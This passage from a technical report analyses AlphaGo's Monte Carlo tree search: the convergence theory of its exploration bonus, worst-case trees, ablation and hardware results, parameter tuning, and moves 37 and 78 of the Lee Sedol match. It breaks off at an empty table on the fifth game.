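The prior causes a deeper difference. Suppose a move has had 100 of a position's 10,000 visits. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to 1, the average of 100 rollouts typically has an error of up to 0.1. The theorem's bonus, again with a constant of 1, is 1.0, or ten times that error. AlphaGo's bonus is almost the same, 0.99, if the move's prior is 0.2. If the prior is 0.001, the bonus is 0.005, a twentieth of the typical error. So when the policy network gives a move a very low prior, the bonus is too small to cover the error. A proof along the lines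 of Shah and colleagues needs a bonus that covers the error for every move, so it would have to exclude low priors or assume that they are right. Rosin's bound allows for a misleading predictor, but only for a single bandit.

Go also violates other assumptions of the theorem. The theorem covers one decision-maker, but Go has two players with opposite aims. It relies on discounting to shrink errors at the leaves, which Go doesn't have. It also assumes that every position has a single best move. Under perfect play every Go position is either won or lost, so a position with 250 legal moves will often have many equally good ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári had written that ties are easy to handle, but Shah and colleagues' bound on the number of visits to an inferior move grows without limit as the gap to the best move shrinks to zero.

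Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, accepts the correction and calls the new rate "dispiriting". The paper shows that plain UCB1 achieves an error of order ln(T)/T if it treats every complete plan for the whole problem as one slot machine. The comparison mainly illustrates that a rate is not very informative without its constants, because UCB1 is faster only in the very long run. It has to try each plan once, and with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps there are already 2^50 plans, about 10^15.

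Polynomial bonuses have since become common in convergence proofs, and several papers from 2026 extend them to new problems. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves the same rate as *POLY-HOOT* under more general conditions, including random outcomes. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) replaces the logarithm in the bonus of POMCP, a search method for problems where the player sees only part of the situation, with a polynomial. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses similar bonuses in a search that accounts for risk. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), the constant in the bonus depends on the gap between the best action and the next best, which a program does not know before it searches. None of these analyses includes a policy network's prior in the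 bonus.

Weichart describes the square root in AlphaGo's exploration bonus as a heuristic departure from the "principled UCB1 rule". That is fair for a single bandit, but the 2006 proof that was supposed to justify UCB1's logarithm in a tree no longer does.

### A tree that defeats these bonuses

A search that converges eventually can still take a very long time to do so. Coquelin and Munos showed this with a tree shaped like a chain. At each position, the player can leave and collect a payoff, or continue. In a chain of depth 20, leaving at once pays 0.95, leaving after one step pays 0.90, and so on down to 0 after 19 steps. Continuing all 20 times pays 1. The chain resembles a long sacrifice in a game, where each move makes the position worse until the last one wins.

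The search sees only that continuing gets worse and worse. Orseau and Munos worked out what this does to AlphaGo's rule, assuming that both moves always have a prior of 1/2. Let N_d be the number of visits to the position d steps along a chain of depth D, at the moment when the search is about to reach the end for the first time. Until then, every payoff from continuing has come from leaving at a later point. The average for continuing is therefore at least 1/D below the payoff for leaving, and its bonus has to make up the difference:

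$$c\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{d-1}}}{1+N_d} \ge \frac{1}{D} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad N_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{N_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

Here c is AlphaGo's constant multiplied by the prior. With each step back towards the root, the search has to divide the number of visits by cD and square the result. The visits also at least double with each step, because leaving looks better throughout and gets at least as many visits as continuing. For a depth of 20 and c = 2, doubling alone brings the count to 4,096 at the position eight steps from the root. From there on, squaring takes over:

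| Steps from the root | Visits needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 10,500 |
| 6 | 69,000 |
| 5 | 3 million |
| 4 | 5.4 billion |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^16 |
| 0 | 5 × 10^107 |

A complete binary tree of the same depth has only about a million lines of play, so an exhaustive search would finish almost immediately.

Orseau and Munos summarise the calculation in a general bound:

$$T \ge 2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

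This is doubly exponential, because the depth appears in the exponent of an exponent. For UCT, the corresponding inequality is N_(d−1) ≥ exp(N_d / 2D²). Each step back requires an exponential instead of a square, so the number of nested exponentials grows with the depth.

The numerical examples printed in the paper do not follow from its formulas. For D = 20 and c = 2, the bound above gives 2^256, or about 10^77, and the paper has 2^2048. (The table's figure is higher than 10^77 because the general formula is looser than the step-by-step calculation.) For UCT at depth 16, the formula gives e^32, not e^(e^25). For the bonus √(√N/n) at depth 25, it gives 2^16, not 2^1024. Applying the formulas consistently gives these minimum numbers of simulations:

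| Depth | Lines in a full binary tree | Bonus √(√N/n) | AlphaGo's rule, c = 2 | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | no useful bound | 2^32 | e^32 |
| 20 | 1 million | no useful bound | 2^256 | four nested exponentials |
| 25 | 34 million | 2^16 | 2^4096 | eight nested exponentials |

The bonus √(√N/n) can be slow despite its weak entries, because the proof discards a term that lengthens the wait. Applying the proof's inequality step by step already gives about 3 × 10^12 simulations at depth 25. The original 2007 paper gave 10^156837 for this bonus at depth 20, but it summed a series of exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 instead of 1 + 2 + 4. With the correct sum, the bound falls below a single simulation. Orseau and Munos repaired the proof by adding the doubling argument.

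So the bonus with the proven rate of 1/√T can also require a doubly exponential number of simulations. The two results are consistent because the rate leaves out constants that depend on the depth, and the proof squares those constants at every level.

Coquelin and Munos attribute the problem to bonuses that are too small to be upper limits on the value of a branch. They propose a safe bonus that grows exponentially with the number of moves still to come. At the root of a tree 20 moves deep, it multiplies the usual margin of error by about 77 million, so the search is again spread almost evenly across branches. Another of their methods treats every leaf as a separate slot machine, which is also safe but has to deal with all 2^D leaves. Their preferred method assumes that leaves on the same branch have similar values, and uses this to abandon poor branches early. The chain violates that assumption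 as badly as possible, because its two deepest endings have rewards of 0 and 1.

### Why the trap is rarer in practice

The chain is a worst case, and the proof for AlphaGo's rule depends on conditions that a program can avoid. One condition is that the search keeps revisiting endings. A chain of depth 20 has only 21 endings, so a search that never repeated one would find the best within 21 simulations. Orseau and Munos acknowledge this, and suggest an infinite tree, where the search would have to revisit positions. In Go, skipping known endings would help little because there are far too many.

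The assumption of equal priors matters more. If the policy network gave continuing a prior of 0.9 at every step, the search would follow the chain almost to its end before the differences in value had much effect, and would need roughly a hundred simulations. If the network gave leaving the higher prior at every step, the search would take even longer than with equal priors. The proof also assumes that the estimated value is the plain average of the payoffs seen so far. A value network that detected the winning end from a distance would remove the trap by making continuing look good on the first visit.

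In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) measured how much good evaluations help a search with a logarithmic bonus and no priors. They took a UCT program for chess and replaced its random rollouts with the evaluation function of an existing chess program. With 50 simulations a move, the modified program scored 55% against the original with 10,000. With 1,000 simulations, it scored 96.5%.

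Typical trees are also easier than the chain. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's tests on random game trees up to 20 moves deep, the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of lines in the tree. Even with their modified bonus, this is far slower than doubly exponential growth.

Some games fall between these extremes, with a few critical moves deep in the tree. Ramanujan and colleagues built artificial trees with a hidden winning strategy and found that UCT's convergence time grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. Part of the reason is that a position's average still includes the results of earlier bad choices long after the search has found the right move. The opponent also switches to another reply whenever the current one starts to look bad, so the search cannot settle on a single line.

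Chess has many such positions. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, Ramanujan and colleagues found at least one position where searches of two and eight moves, counting each player's moves separately, gave very different values for the best move. Even with the good evaluation function and 50,000 simulations, their UCT program was only about as strong as a minimax search two moves deep. They concluded that the difference between chess and Go came more from the shape of the two games' trees than from the quality of the evaluation.

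## How much did each part add to AlphaGo's strength?

Worst-case proofs are little help in predicting how well a program plays Go, so the evidence for AlphaGo's design comes mostly from games. In 2015 Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between AlphaGo, several versions of it with parts removed, and the leading Go programs of the time. They also varied the hardware and arranged a match against a professional. DeepMind tuned the search further before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. These experiments show fairly well what the networks, the rollouts and the hardware contributed, but none compared the exploration bonus with a different formula.

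### Results against other programs

With up to five seconds a move, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo. That score was too lopsided to show clearly how much stronger AlphaGo was, so the team also gave the three strongest opponents four handicap stones. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The distributed version, playing without handicaps, won every game against the other programs.

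The handicap was slightly smaller than usual. White normally gives up komi in a handicap game, but AlphaGo kept its 7.5 points because the value network was trained on games with that komi. According to Silver and colleagues, this made four stones worth three free moves instead of three and a half.

AlphaGo also had more hardware, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and Zen used 8, in each case the best configuration the program supported. But this does not explain the lead, because with a single GPU and only two seconds a move, AlphaGo was still rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone.

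### Removing the networks or the rollouts

The team then switched off parts of the single-machine version and let the reduced programs play each other and the outside programs, again at five seconds a move.

| Version | Source of priors | Evaluation | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | policy network | value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Rollouts only | policy network | rollouts | 2416 |
| Value network only | policy network | value network | 2177 |
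| No policy network | small patterns | value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| No policy network, value network only | small patterns | value network | 1655 |
| Policy network alone | no search | none | 1517 |
| No policy network, rollouts only | small patterns | rollouts | 1457 |

Search added 1,373 points to the policy network. The policy network added 813 points to the search, but the versions without it still had priors from the tree policy, the pattern-based model that normally supplies them until the policy network has processed a position. The 813 points are therefore the deep network's advantage over the shallow tree policy. The table has no version that searched without priors.

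A part's contribution also depends on what else is in the program. The policy network added 959 points when rollouts did all the evaluation, but only 522 when the value network did. Evaluating with rollouts alone was 239 points stronger than evaluating with the value network alone when the program had the policy network, but 198 points weaker when it didn't. One possible reason is that a single rollout is a very noisy estimate, so rollouts work well only if good priors concentrate many of them on a few moves. The value network gives a usable estimate on the first visit.

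Some results did not match the ratings. The version without a policy network was rated 560 points above the policy network alone, which should mean winning 96% of games between them, but it won 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 67%. The policy network alone won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone but all of a small number against Zen, which was about as strong as Crazy Stone. An Elo rating combines a program's results against many opponents into one number, so it cannot show which opponents the program does unusually well or badly against.

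### Why two evaluations beat one

The full program won 99% of its games against the version that evaluated positions only with the value network, and 95% against the version that used only rollouts. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two methods complement each other.

If the two methods make different mistakes, averaging them cancels some of the error. Suppose that both have errors with standard deviation σ and that the correlation between these errors is r. The average then has an error of

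$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

The average of the two evaluations has an error 29% smaller than σ if their errors are unrelated, and 13% smaller if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The search probably magnifies this difference, which seems too small on its own to win 95% of games. A search favors the moves with the highest estimates, so it tends to find positions that its evaluation overrates. If only one of the two evaluations overrates a position, averaging them halves the overestimate.

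*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned the program, and the results support this explanation. The team let the weights of the value network and the rollouts change during the game, and searched for the best formula for setting them. The best formula gave the value network more weight in the opening and less towards the end, with nearly equal weights around move 150. Chen and colleagues note that the value network was better at judging the whole board early in the game, and that rollouts became accurate in the endgame, when few moves remained. As the program developed, tuning shifted more and more weight to the value network, and the team eventually dropped rollouts.

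The rollouts also ran on CPUs and the value network on GPUs, so removing the rollouts left most of the CPU capacity idle without making the value network any faster. The version without a value network could still use all eight GPUs for the policy network. Some of the full program's advantage may therefore come from better use of the hardware.

### Threads and processors

In a separate set of games, the team varied the number of search threads and GPUs, with two seconds a move. The first table shows the single-machine version with eight GPUs, and the second shows it with 40 threads.

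| Threads | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2203 | 2393 | 2564 | 2665 | 2778 | 2867 | 2890 |

| GPUs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2181 | 2738 | 2850 | 2890 |

Going from one thread to two added 190 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 89. The second GPU added 557 points, far more than any other addition. With one GPU, both networks shared it while 40 threads kept sending positions, so the search probably ran much of the time without the networks' results. Going from four GPUs to eight added only 40 points.

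The distributed version needed a lot of hardware to improve on this:

| Threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Wins against the single machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 | 52% |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 | 68% |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 77% |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 81% |

The smallest distributed system had eight times as many GPUs as the single machine but was hardly stronger, perhaps because it had only 12 search threads instead of 40. The strength ranking of the larger distributed systems is uncertain. The one with 24 threads won 64% of its games against the one with 40, but the confidence interval runs from 43% to 80%.

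Silver and colleagues report a rating of 2890 for the single-machine version and a 77% win rate for the distributed version against it. They give these same figures for both two and five seconds a move, so one of the time limits is probably a labelling error.

### The match against Fan Hui

From 5 to 9 October 2015, the distributed version played Fan Hui in London, with one formal and one informal game each day. In the formal games, each player had an hour, followed by three 30-second overtime periods, known as byoyomi. A player who moves within 30 seconds keeps the period, and a player who runs out of periods loses. The informal games used only byoyomi. Fan Hui chose these conditions in advance, and both sides agreed that only the formal games would count.

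AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until the paper came out at the end of January 2016.

Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, the first and the last. The faster pace may have helped him, but chance alone could explain the difference. If his two wins had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22% of the time.

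These ten games are also the only link between the programs' ratings and human ones. The team fixed the scale at Fan Hui's published rating of 2908 and used all ten results to place the programs relative to him, ignoring the difference in time limits. Eight wins out of ten fit the distributed version's lead of 232 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 48% to 95%, which corresponds to a lead of anywhere from zero to about 500 points. This uncertainty affects the comparison with human ranks but not the differences between programs.

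### Tuning before the match in Seoul

AlphaGo's search has many settings that training does not determine. Chen and colleagues tuned the parameters of the exploration formula, the temperatures of the networks' outputs, the thresholds for adding positions to the tree, the weights of the two evaluations, and the formula for dividing up thinking time. They adjusted three to ten of these settings at a time.

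At first the team varied one parameter at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games against a fixed version of the program, which ran for 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Testing five values for each of six parameters would have taken 8.3 days and could still have missed good combinations.

They therefore switched to Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the win rates measured so far. For every untried combination θ of settings, the model predicts a win rate f(θ) and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tests the combination with the largest expected improvement:

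$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{f(\theta) - f^*,\, 0\}\right]$$

where f* is the best win rate so far. A combination can score well because the model predicts a high win rate or because the model knows little about it, much as a move can in AlphaGo's own search. Each test took only 50 games. The result had a standard error of about seven percentage points, but the model could pool the evidence from similar settings. At the end, the team chose the combination with the highest predicted win rate.

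In two rounds before the Lee Sedol match, tuning the search parameters raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. The paper's abstract instead gives 66.5% as the win rate after tuning the latest version before the match. In the body of the paper, 66.5% is the result for the time formula alone, against an opponent that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move.

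At 30 seconds per move, that opponent would use only 75 minutes over 150 moves, while the rules for the Lee Sedol match gave each player two hours plus byoyomi. Some of the gain may therefore have come from thinking longer rather than from dividing the time better. The best formula allotted the most time around move 150, which is also when AlphaGo's games against itself tended to be decided.

The best search settings were very different from those the team had chosen by hand. They also depended on one another, so in some cases even tuning the parameters in pairs would not have found them. The constant of 5 used against Fan Hui is therefore a poor guide to the one used against Lee Sedol. Chen and colleagues do not list the tuned values or say how much of the gain came from the exploration formula. They cite a 2018 paper on a later program for the formula, so the version they describe may not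 be exactly the one AlphaGo used in 2015.

This dependence between settings also affects the earlier comparison of reduced versions. Silver and colleagues give a single set of parameters and do not mention retuning the search after removing a part. A program that evaluates positions only with the value network might need a different exploration constant, and with the right one it might have lost fewer than 99% of its games to the full program.

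Tuning the search settings also improved the later networks, because it produced stronger players and therefore better training games. The first AlphaGo had trained on games played without search, but the team later generated training games with very short searches, for example a quarter of a second a move. Tuning added 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points to four versions of these fast players.

### The missing test of the bonus

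Nobody has published a test of AlphaGo with a logarithmic exploration bonus instead of its polynomial one, so the effect of the polynomial form alone is unknown. Nobody has published a test without an exploration bonus either.

The closest comparison comes from a much smaller game, Animal Shogi, a miniature form of Japanese chess. Weichart trained programs to play it with 64 simulations a move, using either AlphaGo's rule or the logarithmic rule c√(P ln N / (1 + n)). After training, the program with AlphaGo's rule won 55% of its games against a standard opponent, and the one with the logarithmic rule won 52%. Each figure is the average of three training runs, which ranged from 54% to 59% for AlphaGo's rule and from 48% to 57% for the other. When Weichart modified both rules to account for how much each move's results varied, the win rates were 75% and 71%, again with overlapping ranges. AlphaGo's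 rule did slightly better both times, but by less than the variation between runs. The two rules also differ in how they use the prior and the move's own visits, so even a clear difference would not have shown the effect of the logarithm alone.

A fair test would have to tune the constant separately for each formula, as Cazenave's *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) shows for Go. Cazenave took a program with AlphaGo's rule and a modern network, and added an automatically generated term to the scores at the root. The modified program played the standard version, which had a tuned constant, and both used 32 evaluations a move. The modified program won 55.75% of 400 games with a constant of 0.15, but 47.75% with 0.10 and 50% with 0.20. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the peak at 0.15 may well be luck. With a constant of 0.45 it won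 only 40.25%, so a badly chosen constant can easily outweigh any advantage of the formula.

The test should also include a constant of zero. *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) reports that zero was the best value for UCT's logarithmic bonus in a Hex program with a trained network, as it had been for MoGo in Go. This may not hold for AlphaGo, because its bonus also depends on the probability the policy network assigns to each move.

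DeepMind could have run the comparison in a few days. Chen and colleagues write that a few hundred tests were enough to find good settings. At 50 games a test, tuning a logarithmic version with 200 tests would have taken 10,000 games, or just under three days on the 400 GPUs the team was using. Another seven hours would have allowed 1,000 games between the two tuned versions, enough to measure the difference to within about three percentage points.

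## What happened in the match against Lee Sedol, and what did the search do in it?

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, five months after it had beaten Fan Hui. Lee, a 33-year-old 9-dan professional, had won 18 international titles, according to Fortune (2016). Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, listed the conditions in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. The players would play five games whatever the score, without a handicap, under Chinese rules and with a komi of 7.5. Each would have two hours a game and then three byoyomi periods of 60 seconds, twice the time Fan Hui had chosen for his formal games. The winner would receive a million dollars.

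Most forecasts favoured Lee. He expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Jonathan Schaeffer and the Go programmer David Fotland also predicted that Lee would win. Hajin Lee, a professional who was secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were even. All of them were judging by the October games, in which professionals had found mistakes by AlphaGo, and none had seen the new version. Google wrote after the match that the result had surprised its team too.

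### The version that played in Seoul

The fullest description of this version is in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues that introduced AlphaGo Zero. They call it AlphaGo Lee and say it resembled the published program in most respects, with three main differences.

The version that played Lee Sedol had larger networks, which the team had also trained for longer. The policy and value networks each had 12 convolutional layers with 256 filters, up from 192 in the October match version. The number of weights in an inner layer grows with the square of the number of filters, so each of these layers had about 1.8 times as many weights as before. In the team's earlier tests, a policy network of this width had done slightly better, despite being slower.

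The team had also trained the value network on fast games that the full program played against itself, instead of on games played without search, as before. They repeated this cycle of play and training several times.

The third difference was the hardware, and accounts of it conflict. Many press reports give 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Others say that AlphaGo used about as much computing power as against Fan Hui, when it had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues state that it ran on many machines with 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, in place of the GPUs. This is the most reliable figure because it comes from the team, which later ran the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the same match conditions, to compare it with AlphaGo Zero. The press figure matches the largest system in the 2016 paper's hardware tests, so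 it probably came from there. The reports of similar computing power could still be roughly right, since one TPU can do the work of several GPUs. The team did not say how many CPUs ran the rollouts.

With five seconds a move, this version had an Elo rating of 3739, compared with 3144 for the one that beat Fan Hui. A 595-point lead means winning about 97% of games. In DeepMind's tests, it also won more than half its games against that earlier version after giving it three or four handicap stones. These results come from games between related programs, and DeepMind advised caution about ratings based on self-play. A new version may be good at exploiting the old one's weaknesses, which does not help against a human.

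The program did not learn during the match. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* (2016), one of the developers said in an interview that the same version would play all five games. Lee could adapt from one game to the next.

### The first two games

| Game | Date | Black | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
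| 3 | 12 March | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | 280 |

Every game ended when the loser resigned. Aja Huang of DeepMind, a strong amateur, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

In the first game, Lee tried to unsettle the program with an unusual opening and aggressive play. AlphaGo fought back, and the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* notes that it played much more aggressively than it had against Fan Hui. AlphaGo spent more than a minute on each move and used almost all its time, while Lee resigned with nearly half an hour left. He later said that he had underestimated AlphaGo.

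Lee played more safely in the second game, and the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's own estimate became increasingly confident in the second half. Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned. He told reporters that he was "speechless" and had never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's report on the game, *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

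### Move 37

The best-known move of the match came early in this game. Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo played diagonally above it, on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and builds strength in the centre. Players normally use it against stones on the third line, because pressing on a fourth-line stone lets the opponent take a wider strip of territory along the side.

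The shoulder hit made more sense in light of some earlier moves. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, notes that AlphaGo had played an oddly early forcing move at move 15 and added another stone nearby at move 29. The shoulder hit made these stones work together, and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory in an area where it had seemed to be wasting moves.

Google wrote after the match that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The number comes from the policy network, which learned by imitating human games, so it estimates how often a strong human would choose the move. It doesn't measure how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture also explains the figure as an estimate of human play.

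Priors this low are also common. The network that Maddison and colleagues trained ranked the expert's move among its top ten in 94% of positions. That leaves about 6% for the other 240 or so legal moves, or 1 in 4,000 each on average. Since a few of them will have most of that 6%, a large share of the legal moves in an ordinary position must have priors of around 1 in 10,000 or less. Nearly all moves with such low priors are bad, and move 37 was unusual because the search chose it.

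The search can do this because the prior affects only the exploration bonus, not the estimated value Q. Suppose the search uses the October settings, and the favourite move has nearly all the prior and a Q of 0.1, which is a 55% chance of winning. The unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001 and a true value of 0.2, or 60%, but the search counts its value as 0 until it has tried the move. By the arithmetic given earlier, the search first tries the unlikely move after about 58,000 visits to the position.

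The move's Q then depends heavily on a single rollout. If the value network correctly outputs 0.2, Q is 0.6 when the rollout ends in a win and −0.4 when it ends in a loss. After a win, the move has the highest score by far, and the search returns to it at once. If the next few rollouts go reasonably well, its average settles near 0.2. The favourite's score, including its bonus, is then only about 0.12, so the unlikely move receives almost every simulation. It becomes the most visited move after roughly another 58,000. After a loss, however, the bonus has to make up a gap of 0.5 with half its former size:

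$$0.00025\sqrt{N} = 0.5 + \frac{5}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This takes about 4 million visits. The search can therefore settle on a good move quickly or drop it, depending on how one fast game ends.

At the press conference after the third game, Hassabis said that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second. (DeepMind has also given a figure of 60,000, which may count something else.) If each of the 10,000 evaluations was one simulation, AlphaGo would have tried the move after six seconds and could have preferred it after twelve, well within its usual minute. If the first rollout was a loss, AlphaGo would have needed almost seven minutes to try the move again.

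This shows that the published search could find such a move in the time available, but not that it happened this way. DeepMind had retuned the search before the match and has not disclosed the new constants. It also doesn't seem to have published how many visits move 37 received or what values the search gave the alternatives. In September 2016, it released commentaries on all five games. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) reports that they include the program's assessments during play, which are much less detailed than visit counts.

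Later analysis provides some evidence that the move was good. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the program KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo uses a similar search, so the two programs could share some blind spots, but KataGo learned from its own games, not AlphaGo's. The move's contribution to the win is less clear. Some reports called it the turning point, while the professional An Younggil praised Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

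Move 37 changed how people saw AlphaGo. Google DeepMind's page about the program still quotes Lee as saying that he had thought it was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until one of its moves changed his mind. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes move 37 as the play that showed AI was ready for real scientific problems.

### The third game

Lee returned to his natural attacking style in the third game. AlphaGo defended a weak group, and by the middle of the game it was well ahead. Lee then started a large ko, a fight in which the players can take turns capturing a stone in the same place. The rules forbid recapturing immediately, so each player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. People had wondered whether AlphaGo could handle such fights, because none had come up in the first two games. AlphaGo won the fight and the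 game, which gave it the match.

Michael Redmond, the American 9-dan who commentated for DeepMind, thought no professional could have beaten AlphaGo that day. Lee apologised for disappointing people. He said he had missed chances in the second game and felt too much pressure in the third.

### Move 78

In the fourth game Lee took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, planning to break into it later. Michael Redmond said in an interview the next day that Lee had been trying this strategy since the second game without success (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). By move 77 most commentators thought Lee was losing again. He then placed a stone directly between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. The Chinese 9-dan Gu Li, who had not seen it coming, called it a "divine move".

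Lee played at L11. AlphaGo answered at K10, diagonally below his stone, and within a dozen moves Lee had broken up the centre and taken the lead.

#### Did the move work?

Other professionals soon doubted that the move worked against the best reply. Redmond studied the game overnight and was convinced that it did not. In the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), an early commenter reported that Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee had also failed to make the move work in their live commentary if Black answered correctly. Solomon argued for L10, directly below Lee's stone, which would have immediately threatened to capture it, but still thought Lee had played the best move available because it set AlphaGo the hardest problem.

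The correct reply was not easy to find. An Younggil said he had missed L10 while watching the game, and Solomon noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie, another leading Chinese player, did not discuss it when they went over the move in their streams. All these judgements come from people who analysed the position within a few days. They agree, but are weaker evidence than a long search by a modern program would be.

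#### DeepMind's account

DeepMind disclosed two pieces of data about what happened inside the program, one of which was the prior for move 78. Google put the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37, and Hassabis told BBC radio that AlphaGo had given it a vanishingly small probability.

The other was the program's estimate of its own chances. During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but had only realised it around move 87. He then explained, in a message that WGBH quotes, that he meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87. Taken literally, this is the network's output for a single position, not the search's combined estimate, but he may have been speaking loosely.

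If Redmond and the others were correct, Black could still have answered Lee's move well when AlphaGo began its search for move 79, so 70% may have been a fair estimate. WGBH's conclusion that AlphaGo overrated its chances because it had not understood the move would then be only partly right. The clear error was playing K10 and then continuing to rate the position highly for another eight moves.

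#### What the low prior can explain

Given its search rule, AlphaGo probably did consider move 78, although many people inferred that it lost because it never had. If AlphaGo had a 70% chance of winning, White's likely moves had a Q of about −0.4 from White's side. If untried moves still counted as 0, they would all have looked better, and the search would have examined every legal move within the first several hundred visits. If untried moves started at −0.4 instead, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would have waited about 10,000 visits, or roughly a second. The wait would have been much longer only if the temperature setting had sharpened the priors.

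But a single visit examines a move only shallowly. As long as Lee's move looked no better than its alternatives, its prior would have given it only about 100 visits per million. AlphaGo would have examined it in depth only if the first few evaluations had looked good for White. Apparently they didn't, though this is an inference without the visit counts.

The low prior could have hurt AlphaGo in two ways. AlphaGo may have let the game reach this position without detecting the danger, and it had little of its search tree to reuse when Lee played the move. A contributor called Uberdude made the second point in the forum thread, suggesting that AlphaGo's analysis was much thinner than usual. Another contributor, yoyoma, noted from a chart of thinking times that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to reply. A human professional surprised by such a move would probably have thought for longer.

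Once Lee had played his move, however, the prior AlphaGo had given it no longer mattered. At Hassabis's figure, a minute of search is about 600,000 simulations, which should have been enough to compare K10 with L10 if the difference had been visible a few moves later. As yoyoma pointed out, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high until move 87, so a somewhat longer search at move 79 would probably not have helped. AlphaGo searched again before moves 81, 83 and 85 and still missed the problem, although it was closer each time.

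The cause must therefore lie further down the tree. White's strongest continuation may have included other moves with low priors, which the search neglected in the same way. David Ormerod, a commentator for the website Go Game Guru, suspected something similar and called it a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. Alternatively, the search may have reached the right positions but evaluated them wrongly. Fights between groups that are short of empty neighbouring points can depend on one exact sequence. Fast rollouts are likely to play that sequence wrongly, and a value network has to evaluate the position without playing it out. A larger exploration bonus would have helped with the first problem but not the second, and the published data do not show which one occurred.

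DeepMind did not know at first either. Its researchers went over the key positions with Redmond that evening and again at breakfast, and Hassabis said the team would look for the cause once it was back in London.

After move 87 AlphaGo played a series of moves that lost points. One explanation is that the program counted only wins and ignored the margin. When every sound move probably loses, a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks an obvious answer can score as well as any other move. This is likelier than the British Go Association's explanation, that the moves were attempts to test Lee. Lee, already in overtime, answered accurately, and AlphaGo resigned. Press reports put its threshold for resigning at a 20% chance of winning, while the settings published for the October version imply 10%.

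### The fifth game

The players were due to draw for colours in the last game, but Lee asked to play Black and DeepMind agreed. Lee had won with White, AlphaGo's data showed a preference for White, and he wanted to show that he could also win with Black.

This is the game with the most detailed public record of the program's estimates. Fan (2016), in *Game 5*, gives AlphaGo's own winning chances at several points, along with the continuations it preferred, but no visit counts:

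| After move | 26 | 68 | 80 | 90 | 106 | 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
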